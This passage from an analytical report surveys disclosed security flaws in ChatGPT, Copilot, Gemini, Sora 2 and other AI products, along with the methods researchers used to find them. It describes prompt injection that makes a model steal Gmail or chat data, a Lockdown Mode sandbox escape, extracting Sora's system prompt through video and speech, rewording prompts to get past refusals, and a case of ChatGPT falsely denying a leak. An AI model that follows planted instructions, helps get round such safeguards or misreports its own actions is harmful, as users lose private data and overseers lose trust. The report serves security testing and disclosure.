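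The link led to ChatGPT's real website, so checking the address would not have protected anyone. Menow's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* adds that reviewing one's own shared links, a common piece of privacy advice, doesn't help either, because the attack reached chats that the victim had never shared. Criminals were already getting people to open shared chats. According to The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware*, the company Push Security found that victims arrived through paid search ads. Some of the chats used ChatGPT's code display to show a full fake error page with an infected download. Those victims still had to install something, while Parameter's attack required no installation.

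Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI paid $5,000 for the report and had blocked the attack on the web by 26 October. Parameter published its findings on 28 October. It had tested the attack only between accounts that the researchers controlled, and it found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users. On 31 October, MathLive released version 0.111.2, which by default accepts keyboard messages only from its own site. Other websites that use an older version may also need to update, because OpenAI's fix covers only ChatGPT.

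Researchers had found flaws in shared chats before. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes a researcher's search for a way to run a script on ChatGPT's page. Other accounts could not download a file he had uploaded to a chat, but any account could download the reference files of a public custom GPT by supplying two identifiers. This suggested a way for an attacker to make a shared conversation load a file of their choice. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG injection* describes a later flaw that let an attacker place a deceptive message inside a shared chat using SVG, a picture format that can contain links. OpenAI reportedly switched off link sharing pending a full fix.

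A tester examining such a page should send a message from an unrelated frame to every component that listens for messages, and check whether each one ignores it. The test should include third-party code, because both MathLive and the Arkose Labs component that let websites send instructions to Claude's browser extension came from outside suppliers.

### What Lockdown Mode restricts

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting against data theft, in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. A note dated 4 June extended it to personal accounts. According to the announcement, the setting "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to steal data, meaning that ordinary software blocks them every time, whatever the model has read. This is a better safeguard than training the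 model to refuse, because an attacker can't persuade the software to unblock them.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, gives the current restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Pictures in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | The user can't allow it to use the network |
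| File downloads | Off, though ChatGPT can still work on uploaded files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change |

Like ChatGPT's link check, these restrictions are meant to stop data from leaving and don't prevent the injection itself, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, and its help page lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. For managed workspaces, it advises administrators against enabling any app they don't trust, and against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might be able to see.

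Lockdown Mode came out a week before OpenAI finished closing the DNS channel. The setting stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis but still lets it analyse uploaded ones. Check Point's DNS report includes no test with Lockdown Mode on, so it doesn't show whether the setting would have blocked those lookups.

### The pop-up that escaped

Check Point later found a route through the preview feature that did bypass Lockdown Mode, a month before Parameter reported its own flaw there. The preview's sandbox prompted the user before a page contacted an outside site, but its controls on pop-up windows were weaker. OpenAI intercepted a page's direct attempts to open one, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them run outside the sandbox.

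Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains how Bukhteyev, who also found the cross-account channel, used this gap. He placed a second frame inside the previewed page. Each frame has its own copy of the function that opens windows, and OpenAI had restricted only the copy in the main preview. Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode applied to a window opened from the inner frame, so it could send data to the attacker.

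To steal messages this way, an attacker had to get the victim to chat with the attacker's own custom GPT. The preview could not read the conversation, so the GPT's instructions presumably made ChatGPT write the user's messages into the page's code. This method explains only the theft of text available to the model in that conversation, not of the "entire chat history" mentioned in TechRadar's headline. Parameter's flaw gave access to older private chats. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in the same component.

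The attack was "zero-click" only in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app. In a browser, the user had to open the preview, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The desktop app opened the extra window on its own, so the user only had to chat with the malicious GPT, and nothing on the screen revealed the theft. Check Point also used the window to show a fake ChatGPT update with the app's icon, though the victim had to click a download link. If the victim was logged out, the window could redirect the main page to a fake login form.

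OpenAI removed the two permissions on 18 September 2026. Check Point repeated its test, found that the technique no longer worked, and published on 5 November. Removing the permissions was a sounder repair than extending pop-up interception to inner frames, because code can't use a permission that the sandbox doesn't grant. But after the repair, previews could still send messages to MathLive, which Parameter reported exactly a month later. Lockdown Mode would probably not have stopped Parameter's attack either, because it restricts ChatGPT's tools but leaves sharing on, and Parameter's code ran in the victim's browser with the ChatGPT page's privileges.

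### Caches, logins and an open database

An early example came on 20 March 2023, when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's chats. In its public explanation, OpenAI traced the problem to an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache, a store of temporary copies that saves repeated work. Many requests shared each connection, and replies came back in order. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the unwanted reply stayed in the queue and the next user could receive it. The same bug may have exposed payment details, such as the last four digits of a card, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour period. The data leaked without an attack, after a change to OpenAI's servers increased the number of cancelled requests.

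In the same month, Gal Nagli, a bug-bounty hunter, found a way to exploit a different cache. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT*, reports that Nagli noticed an address that returned a logged-in user's name, email and access token, a key that lets its holder act as that user. Websites often use a cache to keep public copies of files that are the same for everyone, such as style sheets. An attacker could add a style sheet's ending to the address and send the link to a victim. When the victim opened it, ChatGPT's server ignored the ending and returned the victim's details, but the cache stored them as a public file because of the ending. The attacker could then request the same address and collect the token. OpenAI fixed this quickly, but in early 2024 another researcher found a second mismatch between cache and server. The cache stored everything that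 appeared to be under the address for shared chats, but a disguised "go up one folder" in the link led the server to the private account details.

Plugins, an early form of connector, had flaws in their logins. Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, reported three of them in 2023 and published its findings in March 2024, after the companies had fixed them. All three involved OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. The worst was in PluginLab, a framework that many plugin makers used. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* reports that PluginLab would issue an access token to anyone who supplied a user's member ID, without verifying the requester's identity. The ID was a standard hash of the user's email address, so anyone who knew the address could compute it. An attacker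 could then pass the token to ChatGPT and read the victim's private code on GitHub through a plugin called AskTheCode, without the victim clicking anything. The other two flaws each required the victim to click a link. Security Magazine describes one of them, which let an attacker redirect a plugin's login so that it sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

Meta made a similar mistake. It paid Sandeep Hodkasia $10,000 for reporting a flaw that let anyone read private Meta AI prompts and answers, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). Meta's server gave each prompt a number, and Hodkasia found that changing the number returned someone else's prompt and answer. This is almost exactly the same as the invented flaw that exposed Nina's chat.

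In January 2025, Nagli, by then at the cloud-security company Wiz, found a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat text and secret keys, and an outsider could run commands on it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Wiz found the database through a routine check of which DeepSeek servers answered requests from the internet, without needing to prompt the chatbot.

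### What a conventional review could have found

Each of these cases involved a weakness that a reviewer could look for without writing a prompt. The cases differ in what the model then had to do before the victim lost anything.

| Flaw | Weakness in the ordinary software | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's caching bug | Replies got out of step on a shared connection | Nothing |
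| Web-cache takeovers | Cache and server read an address differently | Nothing |
| PluginLab login | No check on who asked for the token | Nothing on the victim's side |
| Meta AI prompts | No check on who owned the prompt | Nothing |
| DeepSeek database | No password | Nothing |
| Shared-link takeover | MathLive accepted messages from any sender | Nothing on the victim's side |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | Sandbox permissions let pop-ups escape | Write the user's messages into a page |
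| DNS channel | Lookups could reach an attacker's server | Encode private data and look it up |
| Cross-account channel | Every account's container could write to one store | Take commands from the store, read Gmail and leave the result |

The shared-link takeover was the most serious of the 2026 flaws in terms of what it exposed, and it was the same kind of flaw as the older web flaws. Web security reviews normally check whether software verifies the sender of a message. A reviewer could also see the wide pop-up permissions in the preview's code without having to persuade a model to do anything.

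The DNS and cross-account channels are harder to classify. Attackers were using DNS to carry data out of closed networks long before chatbots existed, and OpenAI found the underlying problem itself, though Check Point doesn't say how in its account. The hard part is judging how serious such a channel is. On an ordinary hosting service, customers run their own programs on their own data, so anyone who sends data out through DNS lookups is usually taking only their own. A reviewer could reasonably give that a low priority. In ChatGPT, the container may hold a user's medical file while running a program that the model wrote by following instructions in a stranger's text, so the stranger could use the same lookups to steal the file.

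The package store is an even clearer example, because the danger came entirely from a model that could read Nina's mail and would follow instructions in a note. A conventional review could have found that every container could write to the store, but the reviewer would have needed to treat the model as a program an attacker might control to see why that mattered.

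## Video generators

Like a chatbot, a video generator has accounts, servers and web pages, which testers can check in the same ways. It also has parts that matter less in a chatbot: a language model that rewrites the user's request, filters that examine the finished clip, permissions for using people's faces and voices, and marks on the clip that show where it came from.

Most of the published findings concern Sora 2, which OpenAI released on 30 September 2025 with a social app called Sora (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to close on 24 September 2026. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests described here on the app.

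### From a request to a clip

Video models produce better results from detailed descriptions, so a language model may first expand a request such as "a dog surfing." Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes this step in Veo, Google's video generator, where Gemini can add details of the scene, camera movements, speech and sound effects. Developers using Veo 2 can turn the rewriting off. If they leave it on, they see the rewritten text only when their prompt is shorter than 30 words, so a tester who sends a longer prompt doesn't know exactly what the video model received. Running the same prompt with rewriting on and off can show which of the two models caused an odd result.

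OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after Sora made a clip. Before generation, classifiers examined the prompt and any uploaded image, and could block the request. Afterward, other programs examined the clip's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. One of these programs was a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on its content policies. The later checks could stop a forbidden clip that came from a harmless-sounding prompt.

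Sora let users record a "cameo", a reusable likeness of their face and voice, and choose who else could put it in videos. To prevent people from registering someone else's face, the app made users turn their head and read numbers aloud on camera. At launch, OpenAI's policy was to block videos of all other real people, including public figures.

Clips downloaded from Sora carried a moving watermark and metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. OpenAI also had internal tools for tracing clips back to Sora.

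### What OpenAI's test figures count

The system card gives two percentages for each type of content: `not_unsafe`, the share of unsafe clips that the safeguards blocked, and `not_overrefuse`, the share of harmless clips that they let through. To measure these, OpenAI ran thousands of prompts from red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of Sora, which tries to fulfil every request. It then graded the resulting clips and tested its safeguards on them.

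| Type of content | Unsafe clips blocked | Missed per 1,000 | Harmless clips let through | Wrongly blocked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 40 | 96.20% | 38 |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 16 | 97.60% | 24 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 3 | 94.60% | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 49 | 97.00% | 30 |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 45 | 98.67% | 13 |
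| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 32 | 99.11% | 9 |

Self-harm has the fewest misses and the most false blocks, as one would expect from a filter with a strict threshold.

The 95.1% for violence is the share of clips with forbidden violence that Sora's filter blocks. The share of all clips that are free of forbidden violence also depends on how many people ask for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that users make a million clips and 1% of them break the rules on violence. At OpenAI's rates, the filter would block 9,510 of those 10,000 clips and miss 490. It would also block 29,700 of the 990,000 harmless clips. About three in four blocked clips would then be harmless, even though both percentages in the table are above 95%.

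The figures cover only the checks on finished clips, so 95.1% isn't the chance that an attacker fails. The prompt filter might have stopped some of the missed clips earlier, but an attacker can also reword a refused request and try again, which the figures don't measure. The system card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category or any results for the identity check, the watermark or fake news reports.

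The figures also date from launch day. Eight days later, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without a violation error. OpenAI's changes that week probably increased the number of false blocks.

### How Mindgard recovered the system prompt

In November 2025, the AI security company Mindgard published what it believes is most of Sora 2's system prompt. Sora refused when the researchers asked for the prompt directly, so they asked it to put the text into a video (Mindgard, *Inside OpenAI Sora 2*, 2025).

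Sora rendered written text badly. A video model learns to produce pixels that look right without having to get each letter correct, so it may draw something that resembles a word but isn't one. The letters must also stay the same from frame to frame, and in Mindgard's clips fairly legible text soon degraded. Mindgard also tried barcodes, QR codes and grids of coloured squares. These looked convincing, but Sora only approximated the exact patterns a decoder needs.

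Short fragments of text worked better than paragraphs. Mindgard describes making a series of clips that each showed a few characters, running text-recognition software on the frames, and joining the readable pieces. The researchers started with the fragments they trusted most and used later prompts to steer the model towards a plausible continuation. This is a risky way to recover unknown text because the model may produce the continuation the prompts suggest, whether or not the original contains it.

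One fragment mentioned audio transcripts, so Mindgard had Sora read the instructions aloud. Speech preserved the text much better because words come one after another and transcription software can recognise a word even if its pronunciation is slightly off. Clips lasted at most 15 seconds, so the researchers recorded the text in short passages, transcribed each one and joined the transcripts.

The recovered text begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT. For a video request, the model must write some settings, descriptions of the picture and sound, and a transcript of any speech. This suggests that the instructions are for the language model that rewrites requests, and that the video model works from its output. The text also forbids known song lyrics and instructs the model to avoid revealing clothing and copyrighted characters unless the user explicitly asks for them.

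Mindgard warns that the order of the passages is probably not exact. The wording is also visibly damaged, with one sentence repeated and another missing a verb. The published version includes brackets and underscores, which a voice doesn't normally pronounce, so Mindgard may have restored them by hand or taken them from the pictures. Mindgard doesn't report how often two recordings of the same passage agreed.

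OpenAI replied that it knew people could extract system prompts in general and asked to see a draft. It acknowledged the draft on 7 November, and Mindgard published five days later. Mindgard's timeline doesn't show OpenAI confirming the extracted text, and the exact wording remains unverified. The general outline is credible because the hint about transcripts led to a method that worked, and the system card separately mentions scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

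### Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability

Whether the leak counts as a vulnerability depends on whether a system prompt is supposed to be secret. Vendors have often treated system prompts as secret. Mindgard lists 14 past and present instructions from products such as Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that tell the model not to disclose its prompt or rules. The text recovered from Sora contains no such instruction, which fits Mindgard's guess that Sora's refusal came from training.

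Mindgard, which sells security testing and protection for AI systems, advises companies in *Lights, Camera… Leakage* (2025) to protect system prompts like other secret settings. According to the paper, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says developers shouldn't treat a system prompt as sensitive, because they should never put anything sensitive in it. Mindgard answers that developers do rely on system prompts to enforce safety rules, since the alternatives take a lot of work, and that anyone who can read the rules can plan a way around them.

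OWASP has the better argument in a case like this. The recovered prompt allowed copyrighted characters on explicit request, but by then OpenAI had started refusing such requests. Something other than the prompt must have enforced the refusals, so reading the prompt wouldn't have revealed how to get past them. The leak also exposed no user data. It would have been serious if a developer had put a password in the prompt, but removing the password would be a better fix than hiding the prompt.

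A leaked system prompt can help an attacker decide what to examine next. Tenable's attacks on ChatGPT began with the two browsing commands listed in its system prompt, and Sora's prompt could help in the same way. A tester who recovers a system prompt should report what it made possible.

### One user's instructions in another user's video

Sora's cameos had a clearer flaw. The owner of a cameo could save written preferences about how they should look, and Sora appeared to add these to the prompt of anyone who used the cameo. Theo Browne, a software developer, discovered this, and Willison (2025) reported it on 3 October 2025. When Browne saved an instruction that every character should speak only Spanish, the characters in the resulting video did. He also tried an instruction that made everyone except him less than three feet tall.

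The text saved with a cameo allows prompt injection between users. If Nina makes a birthday video with a friend's cameo, the friend's saved text can change how the other guests look and what they say, even though Nina didn't ask for those changes. The attack works only if she chooses that cameo, and she can watch the video before sharing it. Browne's examples changed videos but didn't expose private data. The attack could still affect many people if the owner of a popular cameo let everyone use it.

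Willison inferred the cause from the videos, without seeing Sora's code. OpenAI appears not to have published a reply or announced a fix.

The flaw is hard to fix because OpenAI wanted the owner's text to affect other people's videos. Creative Bloq reports that Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, told users they could write restrictions such as "don't let me say this word". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*, OpenAI added these controls after criticism of abusive deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people. A later version of OpenAI's safety page presented preferences as one way to protect a likeness. An owner should be able to keep herself out of political videos, but not decide what everyone else in a video says. If both kinds of instruction enter the prompt as plain text, the model cannot reliably accept one and ignore the other.

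If OpenAI had used the restrictions only to accept or reject requests, the restrictions could have blocked Nina's video but not rewritten it. Preferences about appearance would then have needed a separate mechanism, such as a fixed menu. Testers can look for this flaw by saving a harmless preference about other characters in one account and using that account's cameo from another.

### Tests of the likeness check and the filters

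Outsiders also tested Sora's safeguards against impersonation and forbidden content. Colman's *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* describes a test by his company, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora with false news stories for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The news site 404 Media tested the filters on copyrighted characters and a real person in *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem*. 0DIN, a network Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in AI models, collects its Sora reports on a page titled *Sora*.

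| Tester | What they tried | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colman | Registering cameos of CEOs and entertainers | Several people, number not given | Every attempt succeeded |
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | Videos of false news claims | 20 claims, up to three prompts each | 16 claims produced, 11 of them at the first prompt |
| 404 Media | A game, a cartoon and a streamer that Sora had refused | Three published examples, total not given | A video for all three, though the streamer was only a near match |
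| 0DIN | Jailbreaks from outside researchers | Not given | 12 entries |

Colman's result is impressive but hard to weigh without knowing how many people "every attempt" covered. OpenAI did not deny it. In *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, Ostrovsky (2025) reports that a company spokesperson said the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora. Colman told her that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. An independent attempt by someone without Reality Defender's experience would have helped settle how much skill is needed, but none seems to have appeared.

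Colman also reports that his company's detector flagged all the fakes with over 95% confidence. This doesn't show how accurate the detector is, because one that called every video fake would have done equally well. A buyer would also need to know how often it flags real people. The confidence figure is the program's own score, not a measured rate of correct answers.

NewsGuard's test is the most informative because Rubinson and Chomnalez report how many claims they tested and how they chose them. Sora at first refused nine of the 20 claims, but rewording got five of those through, for a total of 16 and the published success rate of 80%. The test used at most 38 prompts, so at least 42% of prompts worked. Rubinson and Chomnalez left out six recent claims about named public officials because Sora's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. If they had included those claims and Sora had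 refused them all, the success rate would have been 62% (16 of 26).

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure of about 96% for political persuasion, which is the share of clips OpenAI had graded as unsafe that its filters caught, whereas most of NewsGuard's clips were fake news broadcasts, and some of the false claims were about companies such as Delta Air Lines and Coca-Cola. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that classifiers have trouble recognising some deceptive content, because whether it is deceptive depends on context. For example, a clip of a newsreader announcing a change in airline policy looks the same whether or not the news is true.

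NewsGuard's analysts also got Sora to generate a lookalike of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 10 October by describing him indirectly. The same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, as did similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerability in those five days, or Sora may have responded inconsistently to the same prompt, and one success is too little evidence to tell which.

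In 404 Media's examples, Sora refused a direct request and then accepted indirect wording. The article doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. The reporter says indirect wording can work because filters often look for particular words, which people can avoid, but acknowledges not knowing how OpenAI's filters worked.

0DIN's 12 entries are weaker evidence about Sora 2 than their number suggests. Four have titles that don't refer specifically to Sora, and three of those mention multiple models. The ratings run from 1.4 to 6.0 on a ten-point scale, and the page labels Sora "low risk". The dates are also misleading. The page dates one entry to 30 September 2025, the day Sora 2 came out, but the full entry, 0DIN's *OpenAI Sora Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hypothetical Anatomy" Tactic*, gives a disclosure date of 13 March 2025, so it concerns the earlier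 Sora. 0DIN rated it low in severity. Five other entries are timestamped within five minutes of one another on 18 December 2025, which suggests they were published as a batch. 0DIN sells access to the full prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the tests from the free pages.

### Bypassed rules and permissive ones

A video generator can produce a video that looks prohibited because someone bypassed a filter or because the product's rules allow it. The vendor can strengthen a bypassed filter, but that doesn't help if the rules permit the video.

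When Sora launched, users could generate copyrighted characters unless the rights holder had opted out, so the many early videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu needed no jailbreak. Within weeks, OpenAI required rights holders to opt in instead and began refusing requests. 404 Media later bypassed this restriction by using indirect wording to generate a recognisable cartoon.

OpenAI loosened its rules on real people. Its *Creating with Sora safely*, published in March 2026, explains that users could now upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos after declaring that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to cameos. But a user who lied about consent would not have had to get past any technical check, whereas Reality Defender's researchers had to fool the camera test.

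A permission can also lead to abuse even when it works as its owner set it. Willison (2025) relayed the account of journalist Katie Notopoulos, who let anyone use her cameo and then found that a stranger had made a fetish video with it. OpenAI's spokesperson told CyberScoop that users could revoke access to a cameo or remove any video that included it, but this helps only after someone has made the video. Willison doubted that any classifier could recognise the full range of fetishes.

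In early 2026, people used Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people who had not agreed to them. Many users only had to ask, and Grok complied. Calling those images jailbreaks would wrongly suggest that the users had bypassed a safeguard. The harm to the people in the images is the same whether or not a safeguard was bypassed, and a permissive product may cause more of it because users need no skill. There may also be fewer jailbreak reports about a permissive product than a strict one, since researchers have less to bypass.

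Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* found an account on X that had posted dozens of such clips since mid-October 2025. The clips broke OpenAI's rules on violence. Their makers may have tried hundreds of prompts for each one, or the filter may have missed ordinary requests, as it missed about one in 20 violent clips in OpenAI's own test.

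### Watermarks and metadata

Removing Sora's watermark took no skill. 404 Media tried three removal services for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and all three worked within seconds. NewsGuard tried one, which took about four minutes and left some blurring where the mark had been. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that she had also seen tools that defeat the C2PA metadata.

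Removing a watermark defeats the safeguard for later viewers, who lose a sign that the clip is AI-generated, but it doesn't give anyone access to another person's account or data. People may not notice a watermark even when it is left on. NewsGuard found three Sora videos of police supposedly detaining protesters that went viral with the watermark intact, and many viewers appeared to believe them.

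Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to check whether a video is AI-generated. In a later NewsGuard test with 20 Sora videos, reported by The Decoder, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Since 92.5% of 20 is not a whole number, each chatbot must have answered more than 20 times. OpenAI claims that its internal search tools can trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy", but ChatGPT apparently didn't have access to them.

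Tobac and Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that companies should keep using watermarks. A watermark still helps viewers identify AI-generated videos when nobody has removed it. OpenAI said at launch that "all outputs" carried a visible watermark, but in March 2026 it said that "many outputs" did.

### Veo, Grok Imagine and Kling

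Few comparable findings on other video generators are public. Google documents Veo's prompt rewriter and a setting that either allows adults in videos (the default) or blocks people altogether, but not how often the setting fails. Nobody seems to have published a test of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, or Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, that reports the number of attempts, as NewsGuard's test did. There also seems to be no published analysis of a recovered system prompt for either product as detailed as Mindgard's analysis of Sora's.

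Fewer reports about other video generators don't mean that they are safer than Sora. Sora had a million downloads in under five days, according to Ostrovsky, and reporters could see other people's results in its public feed. Researchers could also attack the identity check for its cameos. A product without these features would attract fewer reports even if its filters were worse. To compare two generators, a tester would have to give both the same requests, allow the same number of rewordings and count every refusal.

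## How the flaws were found

Some of the people who found these flaws started by checking a sentence in the vendor's documentation, others by reading the code of a web page, and Theo Browne by saving a strange preference in a Sora cameo. AI models now do part of the searching. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model the company trained to attack its own browser. Hacktron AI's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) is a first-hand account of how three researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's systems.

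### Sixteen disclosures compared

The table compares 16 disclosures about products from five vendors. Each has a published account that gives some idea of how the finder worked, and together they cover every method discussed below. This isn't a random sample. Nine of the disclosures concern OpenAI's products, and people rarely publish failed searches. Finders also tend to leave out their dead ends, so the "method" column is partly a judgement.

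In the last column, "software" means that the attack needed only a mistake in ordinary code or settings. "Model" means that it needed only the assistant to follow instructions in a stranger's text. "Both" means that it needed both.

| Product and flaw | Finder | What an attacker needs | Method | Where the flaw lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: other people's chat titles | Users | Nothing | Ordinary use | Software |
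| ChatGPT's Mac app: planted memory | Johann Rehberger | A web page the victim opens in ChatGPT | Retrying an old attack | Both |
| ChatGPT: comments and search results | Tenable | A website, or a comment on one | Questioning the assistant, chaining | Both |
| ChatGPT: DNS channel | Check Point Research | A prompt the victim pastes, or a custom GPT | Testing a promise | Both |
| ChatGPT: shared package store | Check Point Research | A pasted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Exploring the sandbox | Both |
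| ChatGPT: shared link | Parameter Labs | A link the victim opens | Inspecting the page, chaining | Software |
| ChatGPT: forum login | Hacktron AI | An image upload to OpenAI's forum | AI-assisted search, chaining | Software |
| Atlas: resignation email | OpenAI | The victim's email address | Automated search | Model |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak | Aim Security | The victim's email address | Inspecting the page's policy, chaining | Both |
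| Copilot: control of the sandbox | Eye Security | A Copilot account | Exploring the sandbox | Software |
| Copilot enterprise search: SearchLeak | Varonis | A link the victim clicks | Retrying an old attack, chaining | Both |
| Consumer Copilot: CoSnitch | Varonis | A link the victim clicks | Questioning the assistant | Both |
| Gemini: calendar invitations | Nassi, Cohen and Yair | A calendar invitation | Planting an instruction | Model |
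| Comet: Reddit comment | Brave | A comment on a page | Planting an instruction | Model |
| Claude for Chrome: forged click | Manifold Security | A rogue extension in the victim's browser | Inspecting the code | Software |
| Sora 2: cameo preferences | Theo Browne | A cameo that other people use | Ordinary use | Both |

Thirteen of the 16 attacks needed a mistake in ordinary software, and 11 needed a model that followed the attacker's text. In the eight that needed both, the software mistake was usually decisive. Researchers already knew that models follow planted text, so the finder's discovery was a way to get the text to the model or get data out. These numbers depend on the choice of cases. Adding ten jailbreaks to the table would make model-only cases half of the total.

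Brave and Nassi's team both used the simplest method, planting an instruction, which requires little more than an account and a web page. This method can't find flaws that don't involve the model, and a failed attempt may only mean that the instruction was poorly worded.

### Documentation and page code

A vendor's promise is a specific claim that testers can try to disprove. OpenAI said ChatGPT's container could not make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research sent data out through DNS lookups, which aren't direct connections, so OpenAI's statement was still literally true. But a user would have concluded from it that an uploaded medical file couldn't leave the container. Testers do better to restate the promise in the user's terms ("nobody else can get this file") and test that.

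Testing a vendor's promises takes little effort and produces a strong report, since the vendor can hardly call a broken promise intended behaviour. But the vendor's own staff can run the same test, and OpenAI had already found this problem itself. The method also misses anything the vendor made no promise about, such as who can write notes in an internal package store.

Anyone can read a web page's code and content security policy, because the browser has to download both. Goyal (2026) writes in *Do the Math* that the shared-link attack began with a question about what ChatGPT's isolated preview could still communicate with, and the answer was MathLive's keyboard.

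Willison (2026) explains in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that MathLive then inserted the attacker's HTML in a way that didn't run scripts directly, but the HTML could include a new frame with no sandbox restrictions. ChatGPT's policy still blocked scripts written into the page and accepted script files from only a handful of sites. One was YouTube, and a YouTube service would return the attacker's script in its reply. The browser ran the script because it came from an approved site.

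Aim had found the Teams relay for EchoLeak in much the same way, by working through Copilot's list of approved sites. Inspection like this takes skill with browsers but no special access. It can't show what happens on the vendor's servers, so nobody reading ChatGPT's page code could have found the 2023 caching bug.

### Questioning the assistant

Asking an assistant about its own tools takes almost no effort. Varonis found CoSnitch this way, and Tenable's work began with the browsing commands in ChatGPT's system prompt. But the answers may be false, as ChatGPT's denial was during the DNS leak. The useful answers are those a tester can check elsewhere, such as the name of a command or a setting in a link.

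An assistant also can't describe parts of the product that its input and training don't cover. The model that produced Parameter's graph presumably had no information about the keyboard code that the page would load alongside the graph.

### Exploring the sandbox from inside

If an assistant can run code, a tester can have it list its files, running programs, the services it can reach and any credentials it holds. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials ChatGPT's container used to fetch software packages also allowed changes to the notes attached to those packages. Check Point's researchers therefore didn't need to steal a password or gain extra privileges.

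The security company Eye Security found a flaw in a code sandbox that Microsoft added to Copilot in April 2025. According to FAUN.dev, a link digest for programmers, a script with full administrator rights called a helper program by name. An attacker could put a different program with that name where the script would find it first. Microsoft had patched the flaw by 25 July. What an attacker could gain from full control of the sandbox depends on what it holds and can reach, and FAUN.dev mentions no theft of data.

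In a talk abstract from AppSec Day Israel (2026), the speakers claim to have achieved lasting administrator control of ChatGPT's container and a covert channel between accounts through a shared package manager. The abstract contains no measurements and no response from OpenAI, so the claims remain unsupported until the speakers publish the details.

This method needs patience, and it misses everything outside the sandbox, including Parameter's browser attack.

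### Chaining small flaws

Many of the attacks that stole data combined several weaknesses that each looked minor alone. For example, a relay on an approved site is harmless until something else puts private data in the address. A vendor that reviews each part separately may fix none of them. Even a complete chain's severity can be hard to judge. According to Estado de Minas' *Um simples link compartilhado escondia um risco no ChatGPT*, OpenAI raised the severity of Parameter's report from P2 to P1 three days after receiving it.

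Chaining probably takes the most work of any method when done by hand. Aim spent about three months learning how Copilot worked. OpenAI offers up to $100,000 for critical flaws, but CyberMaterial (2025) put OpenAI's average recent payout below $800 and its highest publicly listed reward since May at $5,000. Parameter also got $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap". A person working alone for three months would earn about $1,700 a month from that sum. This may help explain why the long chains in the table come from companies, most of which can also use the research as advertising.

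Finders have little reason to continue once a chain works, so weaknesses that it didn't need may stay unexamined.

### Retrying old attacks

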